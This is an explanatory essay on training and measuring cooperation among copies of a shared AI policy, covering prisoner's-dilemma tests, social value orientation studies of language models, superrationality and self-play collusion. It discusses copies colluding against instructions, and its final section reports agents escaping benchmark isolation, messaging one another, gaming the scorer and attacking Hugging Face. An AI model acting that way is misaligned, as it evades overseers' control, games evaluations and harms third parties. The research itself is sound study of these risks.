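| Both copies' | Sum of both | +4 | Cooperation |
| Each copy's, in separate samples | That copy's own | −3 | Defection |

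A mask with the two speakers swapped could produce the second row, which trains copy 2 to help copy 1 and ignores any reward copy 2 loses by doing so.

To train each copy on its own return, a program can turn each conversation into two training samples. In copy 1's sample, copy 2's words appear as input but are masked out of the loss, and the reward is copy 1's. In copy 2's sample, the roles are reversed. A single sequence also works if each token uses the advantage of the copy that wrote it.

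Joining the texts can cause another error if the copies had private information. If copy 1's secret instructions come before copy 2's reply in the joined sequence, the model computes the probability of that reply given those instructions during training, even though copy 2 generated it without them. The update then changes how the model behaves in a situation that never occurred. Separate samples avoid this because each contains only what was in that copy's context.

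Sharing a reward can make sense, for instance when agents are solving one problem together. One sequence with one reward then gives the intended objective, but in a negotiation it usually doesn't.

### A check with the prisoner's dilemma

With so many places to make the choice, running a test is often easier than reading all the code. The prisoner's dilemma used throughout works well because the two main objectives lead to opposite behavior:

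1. Write a one-step environment with two agents and the payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1. Give both agents the same constant observation.
2. Train one shared policy with the wrappers, critic, advantage code and loss of the real task.
3. Start with cooperation near 50 percent, and turn off any bonus for random behavior.
4. Record how often the agents cooperate until that share stops changing. Don't rely on the reward curve.

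By the thresholds found earlier, a fall to 0 means that the other copy's return has a weight below 1/4, and a rise to 1 means a weight above 2/3. If cooperation settles at a share p in between, rearranging the earlier formula gives the weight:

```
w = (1 + p) / (4 − p)
```

A finer test of small weights is a game in which cooperating lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises the other agent's by b. The policy should then learn to cooperate only if w is greater than 1/b, so a test with b = 20 would detect any weight above 0.05.

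Full cooperation could come from either a one-return joint or a summed-return estimator. To tell them apart, repeat the test with an agent indicator, so that the policy can choose a separate probability of cooperating in each seat. Then multiply all of seat 2's payoffs by 10. The expected results are:

| Training | No indicator | Indicator, equal payoffs | Indicator, seat 2's payoffs × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
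| Own-return | Both defect | Both defect | Both defect |
| Summed-return | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Only seat 1 cooperates |
| Seat 1's return for both | Both cooperate | Only seat 2 cooperates | Only seat 2 cooperates |
| Seat 2's return for both | Both cooperate | Only seat 1 cooperates | Only seat 1 cooperates |
| Sum, after scaling each seat's returns to equal spread | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |

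When payoffs are unequal, training on the summed return teaches seat 1 to give up a little so that seat 2 can gain a lot, and seat 2 to keep its larger payoffs. If both seats still cooperate, the program is probably scaling each seat's returns before adding them. Runs with an indicator must be long enough for the seats to learn different behavior.

Detecting two of the errors described earlier requires a different game or a delay. Subtracting the same episode's average return as a baseline also leads to defection here, so it looks like ordinary own-return training. The Stag Hunt can distinguish the two, because a policy that starts at 90 percent stag should switch to hare only with that baseline.

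A one-step game can't show whether a critic predicts the copies' average return. Testing for this requires a game that keeps both choices visible in the state and delays the payoffs. With λ = 0.95, the value in SocialJax's settings, a critic that predicts this average should produce full cooperation once the delay reaches 32 steps.

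## How can the weight a trained policy places on others' returns be measured?

The effective weight w, which has so far described an update, can also describe a finished policy. It is then the value of w at which further training would not change the policy. In the running prisoner's dilemma, the formula from the last section's check, w = (1 + p)/(4 − p), gives this value, so a shared policy that cooperates two-thirds of the time (p = 2/3) has w = 0.5. If the policy always defects, its behavior shows only that w is at most 1/4, and if it always cooperates, only that w is at least 2/3. A policy that always cooperates might therefore value the other copy's return at 70 percent of its own or at twice its own.

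The effective weight describes only how the finished policy behaves, whatever the cause. In the game from the RLlib forum, agent B cooperated as if it placed a weight above 1/3 on A's return, but it did so because the network could not tell the two seats apart. Perturbing the network's parameters, as in the test from the section on evolution strategies, shows what an update takes into account.

### Choices in which helping has a price

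The most direct way to measure the weight is to offer the agent a chance to give up c of its own return so that another agent, which cannot repay it, gains b. An agent with weight w helps if wb is greater than c. If c is 1, an agent that helps when b is 4 but not when b is 2 has a weight between 1/4 and 1/2. Testing values of b between 2 and 4 narrows the range.

This test works if the agent understands the offer, expects nothing in return and responds sensibly to payoffs it did not see in training. A language model can read new payoffs in its prompt, but a network trained on a single game usually can't, so the tester has to look for suitable moments within that game. In Coins, for example, a player who takes a coin of the other player's color gains 1, and the other player loses 2. A policy that doesn't take these coins in the last steps of an episode, when the other player has no time to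 respond, behaves as if w were above 1/2.

### Social value orientation

Psychologists use a standard set of such choices to measure social value orientation, the relative importance a person gives to their own and other people's outcomes. In the Slider Measure, a person answers six questions, each with nine ways to divide points between themselves and a stranger. The score is an angle:

```
angle = arctan( (average for other − 50) / (average for self − 50) )
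```

By the usual cutoffs, a person is competitive below −12.04 degrees, individualistic up to 22.45, cooperative up to 57.15 and altruistic above that.

The tangent of the angle would equal w if the options lay on a full circle, but the six questions offer points along straight lines. An agent that adds w times the other's points to its own nearly always picks one end of a line. On the published options, any weight from 0.05 to 0.35 therefore gives a score of about 8 degrees, and any weight from 0.55 to 0.9 gives about 37. In the prisoner's dilemma, a policy with w = 0.6 would cooperate 87.5 percent of the time and one with w = 0.9 would always cooperate, yet both would get the same score.

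Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, gave the Slider Measure to eight language models. They asked each model for its own preferred choice or for its prediction of a participant's choice, and listed the options in the usual order or in reverse. Both the question and the order affected the scores. With the usual order, GPT-5.4 scored as self-interested when asked for its own choice but as prosocial when asked to predict a participant's.

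The same models played the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game and take 75 percent of a growing pot or pass to the other player. A model's angle did not predict how it played. In the version where passing on the last turn splits the pot equally, GPT-5.1 always passed, even on the last turn, when the other player could no longer repay it. GPT-5.4 always ended the game from the third turn on. But when the prompt described a person's answers to the six questions and told the model to act accordingly, answers with higher angles generally made it less likely to end the game. Saponara and colleagues conclude that the models can act out a preference someone gives them without having a stable one of their own.

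Many studies use the angle to set a preference rather than measure one. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) built the angle into the rewards of reinforcement-learning agents in two games where players' interests partly conflict. Agents from populations with varied orientations learned policies that performed and generalized better than those of agents from uniform populations. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (2025) assigned angles from −15 to 60 degrees to five language-model players who had to keep a shared Mars settlement running, and 81 percent of the games ended in survival.

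Converting such an angle into a weight depends on both the number of players and the reward formula. In the Mars game, the angle compares a player's own reward with the average of the other four. If a player simply added the two in the proportion the angle implies, 60 degrees would mean a weight of 1.73 on that average, or 0.43 on each other player. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) explains that the reinforcement learning method instead rewards an agent for approaching a target distribution between its own and others' rewards, which is why agents set to 0 degrees in SocialJax had a reason to hold the others' rewards down. Agents with a preset preference are still useful for testing a measurement, because the tester can check the result against that preference.

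### Working backward from play

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from recorded behavior and searches for rewards that would explain it. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, apply it to groups of n agents in which agent i pursues

```
R_i = r_i + λ_i/(n − 1) · Σ_{k≠i} r_k
```

Here r_i is the agent's own reward and λ_i is its altruism level, so the weight on each of the other agents is w = λ_i/(n − 1).

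An agent's behavior in one group can leave both its own rewards and its altruism level uncertain. A cook who keeps filling the pot may enjoy cooking or may want a colleague to earn a reward for the finished dish. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing each agent in two groups determines its altruism level exactly and its own rewards up to a constant, provided events unfold differently enough in the two groups. The proof assumes that agents know one another's rewards, that each is equally altruistic toward all the others, and that they play a noisy equilibrium whose noise level the researcher knows.

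One test used random three-player games with 512 states and 200 recorded episodes. On a scale where 1 is the error of random guessing, the main method's error in the altruism levels was 0.024 when the episodes came from four groups and 0.352 when they came from one. A method that assumes equilibrium play outright had errors of 0.040 and 0.059, a much smaller difference. In a kitchen game with three cooks, two of whom worked at a time, the main method's error was 0.008 with all three pairs and 0.076 with one.

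Someone studying a trained policy often has an advantage over these researchers because the designer wrote down each agent's own reward. But copies of the policy always interact with each other, so to vary the group, a tester has to replace a copy with an agent that runs on a different policy. The tester can also use this swap to check the assumption that the agent is equally altruistic toward everyone.

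Imperfect play is another source of error. An agent may contribute little to a common pot because it does not care about others, or because it doesn't look far enough ahead to see the benefit. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate preferences together with five habits: random lapses, imprecise choices, discounting of the future, looking only one step ahead and repeating the last action. They used 500 varied scenarios in each of three social dilemmas and told the models the exact rule their partner would follow, so that wrong guesses about the partner could not be mistaken for generosity. Their formula splits the value an agent puts on money, with a share θ on its partner's earnings and the rest on its own. This corresponds to w = θ/(1 − θ) if the agent has no other concerns.

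The study tested three open-weight models, each with about 30 billion parameters, under 24 sets of instructions about what to value. Preferences estimated from 15 separate choice tasks, ten established and five new, did not consistently predict how the models played the dilemmas, but preferences estimated from one dilemma did help predict play in the others. This agrees with the Centipede results and suggests measuring w in games that resemble the policy's actual task.

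### Valuing the other's return, or choosing as if it chose the same

Copies can also cooperate for a reason that none of these formulas includes. An agent may give no value to its copy's return but choose the action that would be best for itself if the copy chose the same. Write x for the agent's probability of cooperating, y for its partner's, and u(x, y) for the agent's expected return. The two preferences are

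```
altruistic:    u(x, y) + w · u(y, x)
same-choice:   (1 − κ) · u(x, y) + κ · u(x, x)
```

The same-choice formula comes from *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013), which calls κ the degree of morality. An agent with κ = 0 is selfish, and one with κ = 1 follows a version of Kant's rule to act only as one could want everybody to act. For larger groups, *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) defines the same-choice value as an agent's expected payoff if each other player independently switched to the agent's strategy with probability κ.

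Between copies in the prisoner's dilemma, both preferences have the same slope. Differentiating either formula with respect to x and then setting x = y = p gives

```
−(1 + p) + w(4 − p)        (with κ in place of w for same-choice)
```

Alger and Weibull show that this agreement holds in general for the slopes at a point where both players act the same way. With the running payoffs, their thresholds for the prisoner's dilemma equal those for w. Observing only copies therefore can't reveal which preference a policy has.

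The two preferences correspond to different ways of training. Adding w times the partner's reward to an agent's own and using the own-return estimator trains an altruistic preference. A one-return joint estimator never adds another agent's reward, but it credits an action with the effect of changing every copy, which corresponds to κ = 1. If a policy trains only with copies of itself, its training does not determine how it would treat partners that behave differently.

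#### The parallel in biology

Biologists know the same inequality as Hamilton's rule, after William Hamilton. A gene that makes its carrier help a relative spreads if

```
r · b > c
```

where c is the cost to the helper, b the benefit to the relative and r their relatedness, which is 1/2 for full siblings. In the prisoner's dilemma, the condition is r(4 − p) > 1 + p, with r in the place of w.

Alger and Weibull ask which preferences would survive if evolution acted on preferences instead of actions. In their model, people can't see one another's preferences, but those with a rare new preference meet each other more often than by chance. Under certain conditions, the stable preference is the same-choice one, with κ equal to the excess probability of meeting one's own type. The population in the section on evolution strategies has the same structure, since its members met their own copies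 with probability r.

A reply, *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists*, gives a counterexample to the main theorem and a way to repair it. It also shows that if players can settle on mixed equilibria, any stable preference leads to the same behavior as ordinary altruism. The claim that evolution favors the same-choice rule is therefore less certain than the distinction between the two preferences, which follows directly from the formulas.

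### A partner whose behavior is visible

To separate the preferences, the tester can let the agent see that its partner follows a fixed rule. Suppose the partner always cooperates and both weights are 0.5. If an altruistic agent cooperates, it values the outcome at 3 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5. If it defects, it gets 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so it defects. A same-choice agent maximizes

```
0.5 · u(x, 1) + 0.5 · u(x, x)
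```

This equals 3 for always cooperating or always defecting, and reaches its maximum of 3.125 for cooperating half the time. In ten games, the altruistic agent would never cooperate, while the chance that the same-choice agent never cooperates is less than one in a thousand.

Trying several partners also separates these preferences from tit-for-tat. The table gives the share of games in which the agent cooperates:

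| Agent | Partner always defects | Partner cooperates 2/3 of the time | Partner always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Altruistic, w = 0.5 | 1 | Any share | 0 |
| Same-choice, κ = 0.5 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Tit-for-tat, after the first round | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |

The altruistic agent cooperates with a defector because, in this game, doing so lowers its own reward by only 1 and raises its partner's by 4. Cooperating with a cooperator would lower its own reward by 2 and raise its partner's by 3.

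A partner that always cooperates distinguishes altruistic agents from same-choice agents only for weights between 0.4 and 2/3. Below that range both kinds of agent always defect, and above it both always cooperate. For higher weights, the Stag Hunt works better. If the partner always hunts hare, an altruistic agent also hunts hare at any weight, because hunting stag alone would lower its own return by 1 without raising the partner's. A same-choice agent hunts stag if κ is above 2/3. The public-goods game can't distinguish the two, because the cost and benefit of a contribution don't depend on what the others do, so equal weights always lead to the same choice.

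A same-choice agent can leave the other player worse off than a selfish agent would. Alger and Weibull describe a country where everyone takes action A. If both players take A, they get nothing. If one takes A and the other B, the first gets 2 and the second 1. A visitor who is selfish or fully altruistic takes B, so the local player gets 2. A same-choice visitor (κ = 1) tosses a coin, because that would be best if both players did it, so the local player gets only 1 on average.

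Choices in which an agent must give up some of its own return to help another can also separate the preferences, if the agent knows that it will always be the giver. An altruistic agent still has a reason to give, but a same-choice agent does not, because it would never receive anything under its own rule. If the roles are assigned at random before each game, the same-choice agent has a reason to give as well, because a rule of giving also benefits it when it is the one in need.

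### What can pass for concern about others

Reciprocity can be mistaken for weight on others' returns. Tit-for-tat agents cooperate fully with their copies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the formula would give them a weight of at least 2/3, even if they care only about their own future rewards. Playing a single game removes that motive, but an agent may still respond to what its partner has just done.

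Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, show how this can affect a measurement. They had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, play three kinds of two-player game, with six sets of payoffs each, in 50 sessions. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, the second player saw the first player's move before choosing. If the first player had cooperated, the second player received 90 for defecting instead of 45 for cooperating, and defecting left the first player with 10 instead of 45. If the first player had defected, cooperating lowered the second player's payoff by 5 and raised the first player's by 75.

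GPT-4o cooperated in 90 percent of cases after the other player cooperated and in 2 percent after the other defected. If its choices depended only on its own return and a fixed weight w on the other's, w would have to be above 1.29 for it to cooperate after cooperation and below 0.07 for it to defect after defection, so no single w fits. Reciprocity, a dislike of unequal payoffs, or a fixed rule such as "cooperate unless the other defects" could each explain both choices.

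Lu and colleagues fitted a formula with separate terms for being ahead, being behind and same-choice reasoning, and compared the results with those of 112 people from an earlier experiment:

| Fitted parameter | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of being ahead | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Dislike of being behind | 0.035 | 0.16 |
| Same-choice weight κ | 0.05 | 0.10 |

If we ignore the small κ, a value of 0.61 for the dislike of being ahead gives w = 0.61/0.39, or about 1.6, whenever the model has more than its partner. When it has less, the weight is slightly negative. GPT-4o hardly reacted to changes in the payoffs, and Lu and colleagues warn against reading the numbers as its true preferences. Two smaller reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, almost never cooperated in the same games, except when accepting offers in a bargaining game.

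*Entropy bonuses.* Many training programs reward a policy for keeping its actions random, which encourages exploration. With a bonus of size T, own-return training in the prisoner's dilemma settles where

```
−(1 + p) + T · ln( (1 − p)/p ) = 0
```

For T = 0.5, this gives p of about 0.1, and the formula for the effective weight returns 0.28 even for a policy that gives no weight to the other copy. To check for this error, the tester can retrain the policy with all payoffs ten times as large and the same bonus. This removes cooperation caused by the bonus but not cooperation caused by a weight, because w depends only on the ratio of cost to benefit.

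The estimate can mislead if training hasn't finished. A policy moving from cooperation to defection passes through p = 0.5, where the formula gives w = 0.43. The estimate should therefore be treated as a property of the policy only if it is the same across several checkpoints from late in training.

Replacing a copy of the policy with a stranger is informative only if the policy can detect the difference. A policy that cooperates with its copies two-thirds of the time will do the same with everyone if nothing in its input indicates who the partner is. To check this, the tester can change the part of the input that describes the partner, such as its past moves, while keeping the rest fixed, and see whether the action probabilities change.

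If the policy recognizes copies, its weight may differ between partners. Alger and Weibull predict that when people can see which group others belong to, κ will be positive within a group and zero between groups. A policy with κ = 0.5 for copies and zero for strangers would defect against a stranger that always cooperates, as would an altruistic policy with w = 0.5. Only the altruistic policy would cooperate with a stranger that always defects, so a test with that stranger can distinguish the two policies.

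## Does sharing weights alone give copies of an AI model a common objective?

Two copies of a policy respond to the same input with the same probabilities, but it's less clear whether they also have the same objective. This matters most for language models, because a developer may run thousands of copies at once, and copies with a common objective could work together against their instructions.

### One set of weights, two kinds of goal

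The simplest argument for a common objective starts from goals that don't mention the agent. If a policy pursues "as many patients cured as possible", every copy ranks outcomes the same way, and no copy loses anything when another cures a patient. Hubinger's 2020 forum post *Homogeneity vs. heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* argues along these lines that AI systems built from nearly the same model would probably all be aligned with human intentions or all be misaligned.

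The phrase "my reward" means R₁ in copy 1 and R₂ in copy 2, just as two chess players who both want "to win" want opposite results. Philosophers call such expressions indexical. A network that plays both sides of a zero-sum game is the clearest counterexample to the claim that sharing weights gives copies a common objective. Own-return training teaches the same weights to beat the opponent from either seat.

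Drexler's 2022 forum post *Applying superintelligence without collusion* argues that AI systems need not collude, and that developers can make collusion harder by giving the systems different roles and incentives and by limiting their communication. On this view, whether copies of a model share an objective depends on how people train and deploy them.

Training often leaves open whether each copy of a model pursues its own reward or the copies' collective reward. If the model always works alone, or if all copies receive one team reward, the same actions maximize both, so no update can favor one goal over the other. The difference appears only when copies later meet in a situation where their interests conflict.

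A common goal doesn't guarantee joint action either. In the Stag Hunt, suppose both copies care only about their total return. Two hare hunters earn 2 in total and two stag hunters earn 3, but if only one copy switches from hare to stag, the total falls to 1, so copies that each treat the other's choice as fixed will keep hunting hare.

### Choosing once, or at each decision

Another argument for joint behavior applies even if the copies are selfish. A copy deciding what to do knows that the others are running the same computation, so its conclusion is evidence about theirs. Perhaps it should therefore choose as if choosing for all of them.

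Decision theorists have studied a version of this problem in which one person makes the same choice twice. Piccione and Rubinstein introduced the absent-minded driver in 1997, in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. The driver has to take the second exit from a highway to get home, but the two exits look alike and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0. The second leads home, worth 4. If he misses both, he ends up at a motel, worth 1. Before setting off, he chooses a probability q of driving on at any exit he reaches. His expected payoff is

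```
V(q) = 0·(1 − q) + 4·q(1 − q) + 1·q²  =  4q − 3q²
```

The best plan is q = 2/3. But when he reaches an exit, he may have a reason to change it. Under this plan he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two-thirds of the time, so he gives a probability of 0.6 to being at the first. If he keeps that belief and chooses a new q for this exit and any later one, he maximizes

```
0.6(4q − 3q²) + 0.4(4 − 3q)
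```

The maximum is now at q = 1/3, although he has learned nothing that he didn't expect when he made the plan.

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, published the same year, Aumann, Hart and Perry replied that the driver controls only the choice in front of him, while his choice at the other exit stays at q = 2/3. Driving on then gains him 2 on average if he is at the first exit, which has probability 0.6, and costs him 3 if he is at the second, which has probability 0.4. Since 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0, he has no reason to change the plan.

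The same agreement holds for the slopes at any q. At the first exit, driving on gains 4 − 3q. At the second, which he reaches with probability q, it loses 3. Adding these gives 4 − 6q, which is also the slope of V. The prisoner's dilemma is different:

| | Slope when choosing once for all | Slope when choosing at each point, with the rest fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Absent-minded driver | 4 − 6q | 4 − 6q |
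| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 − 2p | −(1 + p) |

The absent-minded driver's two decisions lead to one payoff, as in the team games of Emmons and colleagues. In the prisoner's dilemma, each decision has its own payoff, and the two ways of choosing lead to opposite actions. We therefore can't use the driver's problem to settle what selfish copies should do.

#### Superrationality

In his *Scientific American* column in 1983, Hofstadter defended choosing as if one choice were made for all players, which he called superrationality. He argued that if all the players are equally rational and know it, they will all reach the same answer, so each should pick the answer that is best when everyone picks it. He asked twenty people to choose once whether to cooperate or defect, and applied each person's choice against all nineteen others, with the same payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 used here. Each person would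 have earned 57 if everyone had cooperated and 19 if everyone had defected. Fourteen people defected and earned 43 each, while the six who cooperated earned 15 each.

The main objection comes from causal decision theory, which judges a choice only by its effects. One player's choice does not cause the others' choices, and defecting gives a higher payoff whatever they do. Evidential decision theory also considers what a choice is evidence of. If a copy expects the other to make the same choice with probability s, the expected payoff is 3s for cooperating and 5 − 4s for defecting, so an evidential reasoner cooperates when s is above 5/7 (about 71 percent).

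Sharing weights doesn't by itself make s that high. Copies sample their actions separately, and language models also sample their reasoning, so two copies with the same prompt can reach different answers. Suppose a copy knows only that both cooperate with the same probability p, and considers every p equally likely. If it finds that it has chosen to cooperate, its estimate of the chance that the other will cooperate rises from 1/2 to 2/3. That is still slightly too low, so even an evidential reasoner would defect. Different prompts or roles would further weaken the connection between the copies' choices.

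Own-return training also discourages superrational reasoning in one-shot games. When a language model reasons before it acts, the update adjusts the reasoning along with the action, so reasoning that ends in cooperation becomes less probable, even when the argument is good. A one-return joint estimator would make such reasoning more probable and train the same-choice preference from the previous section.

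#### Cooperation based on similarity

Selfish players can also cooperate without superrational reasoning if they can detect how similar they are. In the setting proposed by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues in 2023, each policy observes a single number before a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which measures how much the two policies differ. A policy can cooperate if the number is low and defect otherwise. If one player switches to a policy that always defects, the number rises, the other player defects too, and the first player's payoff falls from 3 to 1. A causal reasoner choosing which policy to use therefore has a reason to stay similar. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves that this one number supports the same cooperative outcomes as letting players read each other's full code.

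The learning experiments in "Similarity-based Cooperative Equilibrium" included a pretraining step that taught networks to cooperate with copies and defect against random opponents. Training one shared network on each copy's own return would not find this solution on its own. The two copies always have identical weights, so the number measuring the difference between their policies is always zero, and the shared policy would learn to defect as it does in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

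### Why policy-gradient copies defect in repeated games

Repeated play gives selfish copies another reason to cooperate, because a partner can punish defection later. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* tested REINFORCE self-play under conditions that favored cooperation. The game continued after each round with 95 percent probability, the policy saw both players' last actions, and play started as if both had just cooperated. The policy could have learned tit-for-tat or Pavlov, a strategy that cooperates if both players just made the same choice and defects otherwise. But it reliably learned to cooperate only when the payoffs no longer posed a dilemma. According to the paper, this is because more starting points lead to constant defection than to strategies that sustain cooperation.

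A formula from Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, shows why. In their game, cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner b. A strategy consists of two probabilities: p_C, the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and p_D, the chance after the partner defected. The difference r = p_C − p_D measures reciprocity. If a player cooperates in a share x₁ of the rounds, the partner cooperates in a share x₂, and the player's average payoff is

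```
x₂ = p_D + r·x₁          (with the partner's p_D and r)
payoff = b·x₂ − c·x₁
```

Each extra unit of cooperation lowers an agent's own return by c and brings back br, where r is the partner's reciprocity. Cooperating therefore raises the agent's return only if r is above c/b. A new policy that cooperates half the time regardless of the partner's last move has r = 0, so cooperation brings nothing back. Training each agent on its own return then lowers cooperation before reciprocity can make it worthwhile.

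Wolfe and Plotkin study players with separate strategies, but their gradients become simpler when both players use the same one. Up to a common positive factor, the own-return update for a shared policy is

```
change in p_C  =  (br − c) · p_D
change in p_D  =  (br − c) · (1 − p_C)
```

These changes keep (1 − p_C)² + p_D² constant, so for small steps the policy moves along a circle around tit-for-tat, where p_C = 1 and p_D = 0. With b = 2 and c = 1, a policy that starts more than 0.5 from tit-for-tat always ends up defecting, and one that starts within about 0.35 always ends up cooperating. The policy that cooperates half the time starts 0.71 away, so it ends up defecting. Summed-return training moves policies along the same circles but always toward cooperation, because it replaces br − c with a positive number.

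Sharing weights may also remove one route to cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 players with random starting strategies. When all the players had the same learning rate, the population ended up always defecting. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, it settled on generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and sometimes forgives defection. The slow learners were still reciprocating after the others had become unforgiving, which made cooperation worthwhile again. Copies on one network can't learn at different rates, because every update changes all of them at once.

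### Why Q-learning copies can cooperate

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025) prove in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that a different learning rule can take copies from constant defection to cooperation. Both players use the same table of Q-values, which are estimates of the discounted return for each action given both players' last moves. In the simplest version, each player always takes the action with the higher Q-value.

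When both copies have just made the same choice, they look up the same row of the table and make the same choice again. If they start from mutual defection, they therefore only ever experience mutual defection and mutual cooperation. To see how they learn, lower the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 5 to 4, and let the discount factor be 0.6. Suppose the table starts with these values:

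| Last round | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Both defected | 3 | 4 |
| Both cooperated | 5 | 6 |

Learning then goes through three phases:

1. The copies defect and earn 1 per round, which has a discounted value of 2.5. The estimate of 4 falls toward 2.5. Once it drops below 3, both copies cooperate after mutual defection.
2. They still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate between the two. In this pattern, defecting after mutual cooperation is worth about 4.4. Its estimate falls from 6, and once it drops below 5, both copies cooperate after mutual cooperation too.
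3. Constant cooperation is worth 7.5, so its estimate rises from 5 and the copies keep cooperating. Their strategy is now Pavlov.

The starting values have to be optimistic and fall within limits that Bertrand and colleagues derive. If the value of cooperating after mutual defection had started at 2 instead of 3, the copies would never have tried it.

These copies never play a partner that acts differently, so they in effect compare a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, as if choosing once for both. Policy-gradient copies draw their actions independently, so they do play such partners, and they learn from those games to defect.

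Bertrand and colleagues extend the proof to players that occasionally try a random action, and observe similar behavior in deep Q-learning. Random actions produce mismatches, so Pavlov has to deter defection. A defector gains 1 (4 − 3) once and loses 2 (3 − 1) in the next round, when both players defect. Deterrence therefore requires a discount factor above 1/2. With the original payoff of 5 instead of 4, the discount factor would have to be above 1, so Pavlov could not deter defection at any discount factor.

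As with tit-for-tat, this cooperation does not require either copy to give weight to the other's return, since only a player's own rewards update the table. Bertrand and colleagues present the game as a model of firms that each want only their own profit and whose pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high.

### Telling a language model that it faces itself

Language models can respond to a description of their partner even if nobody trained them with copies of themselves. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested this in a 20-round public-goods game. In each round, each player received 10 points and chose how many to put in a common pot, which was multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. With two players, each point contributed lowered the contributor's own total by 0.2 and raised the pair's combined total by 0.6.

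In the first two studies, GPT-4o played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick played Qwen3. The prompt told each model either that it faced another AI agent or, falsely, that it faced itself. It also told some models to prioritize collective welfare and others their own payoff. Each combination ran for 100 games. The table shows how much the average contribution changed when a model was supposedly playing itself:

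| | GPT-4o | Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, both collective | −2.3 | −0.4 | −1.1 | −2.8 |
| Study 1, both selfish | +3.0 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +2.6 |
| Study 2, both collective | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Study 2, both selfish | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

The selfish pairs in Study 1 contributed more when they supposedly faced themselves, as superrationality would predict. (One sentence in the paper reports a decrease, but the paper's table and conclusions give an increase.) For every model except Llama 4, a gap of 2 to 3 points appeared in the first round, before there was any behavior to reciprocate. But the collective pairs contributed less when they supposedly faced themselves. A common goal can't explain this drop, because a player that cares about the group should contribute everything in either case.

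The effect also depended heavily on the procedure. In Study 2, Long and Teplica reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the opponent's identity every round and no longer asked for reasoning. The increase among selfish pairs then almost disappeared for two models and reversed for the other two. In Study 1, Sonnet 4 had sometimes treated the repeated reminders as a hint to change its strategy, which may explain part of the larger effect in that study. Long and Teplica report that the models rarely discussed what it meant to face themselves.

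Only Study 3 used real copies. Four copies of one model played together with identical instructions, in 50 games per condition. The prompts described the other players as AI agents in half of the games and by the model's own name in the other half. The weights were the same in both conditions, so any difference came from the description. With collective instructions, Sonnet 4 contributed up to about 2.5 points more when the other players were called Sonnet 4, but it showed no significant difference with selfish instructions. With selfish instructions, using the model's own name led Qwen3 to contribute up to 2.5 points more and Llama 4 to contribute less. GPT-4o showed no significant differences.

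In these games, models with the same weights did not treat copies in one consistent way, and how the partner was described sometimes affected their behavior more than who the partner was. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may reason about copies more consistently.

### 1,200 agents on one message board

In a much larger case in July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on separate tasks from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through shared software infrastructure and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation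 with a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization.

About 95 percent of the agents were copies of an internal research model and about 5 percent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so agents did not need identical weights to take part. But both models came from the same developer and may have learned similar habits. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but METR's investigation did not cover how the behavior arose.

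The agents' tasks gave them a strong common interest. Many had a task that was impossible to solve as intended. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be exploited through the specified weakness. A general way to fool the automated scorer would have helped all of these agents. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked. Other reasons included finding solutions to particular tasks and gaining access to shared resources. An agent that cared only about its own score could have acted on any of these reasons.

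Some agents went further and risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the group. METR also describes a general inclination to help "peers". But other agents often recruited volunteers that had little to lose, because they had little of their budget left or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. Suppose a volunteer has a 2 percent chance of passing, and its experiment would raise the chances of 100 others by one percentage point each. It gives up 0.02 expected passes and adds 1 among the others, so an effective weight of just over 0.02 on their success would be enough to make it volunteer.

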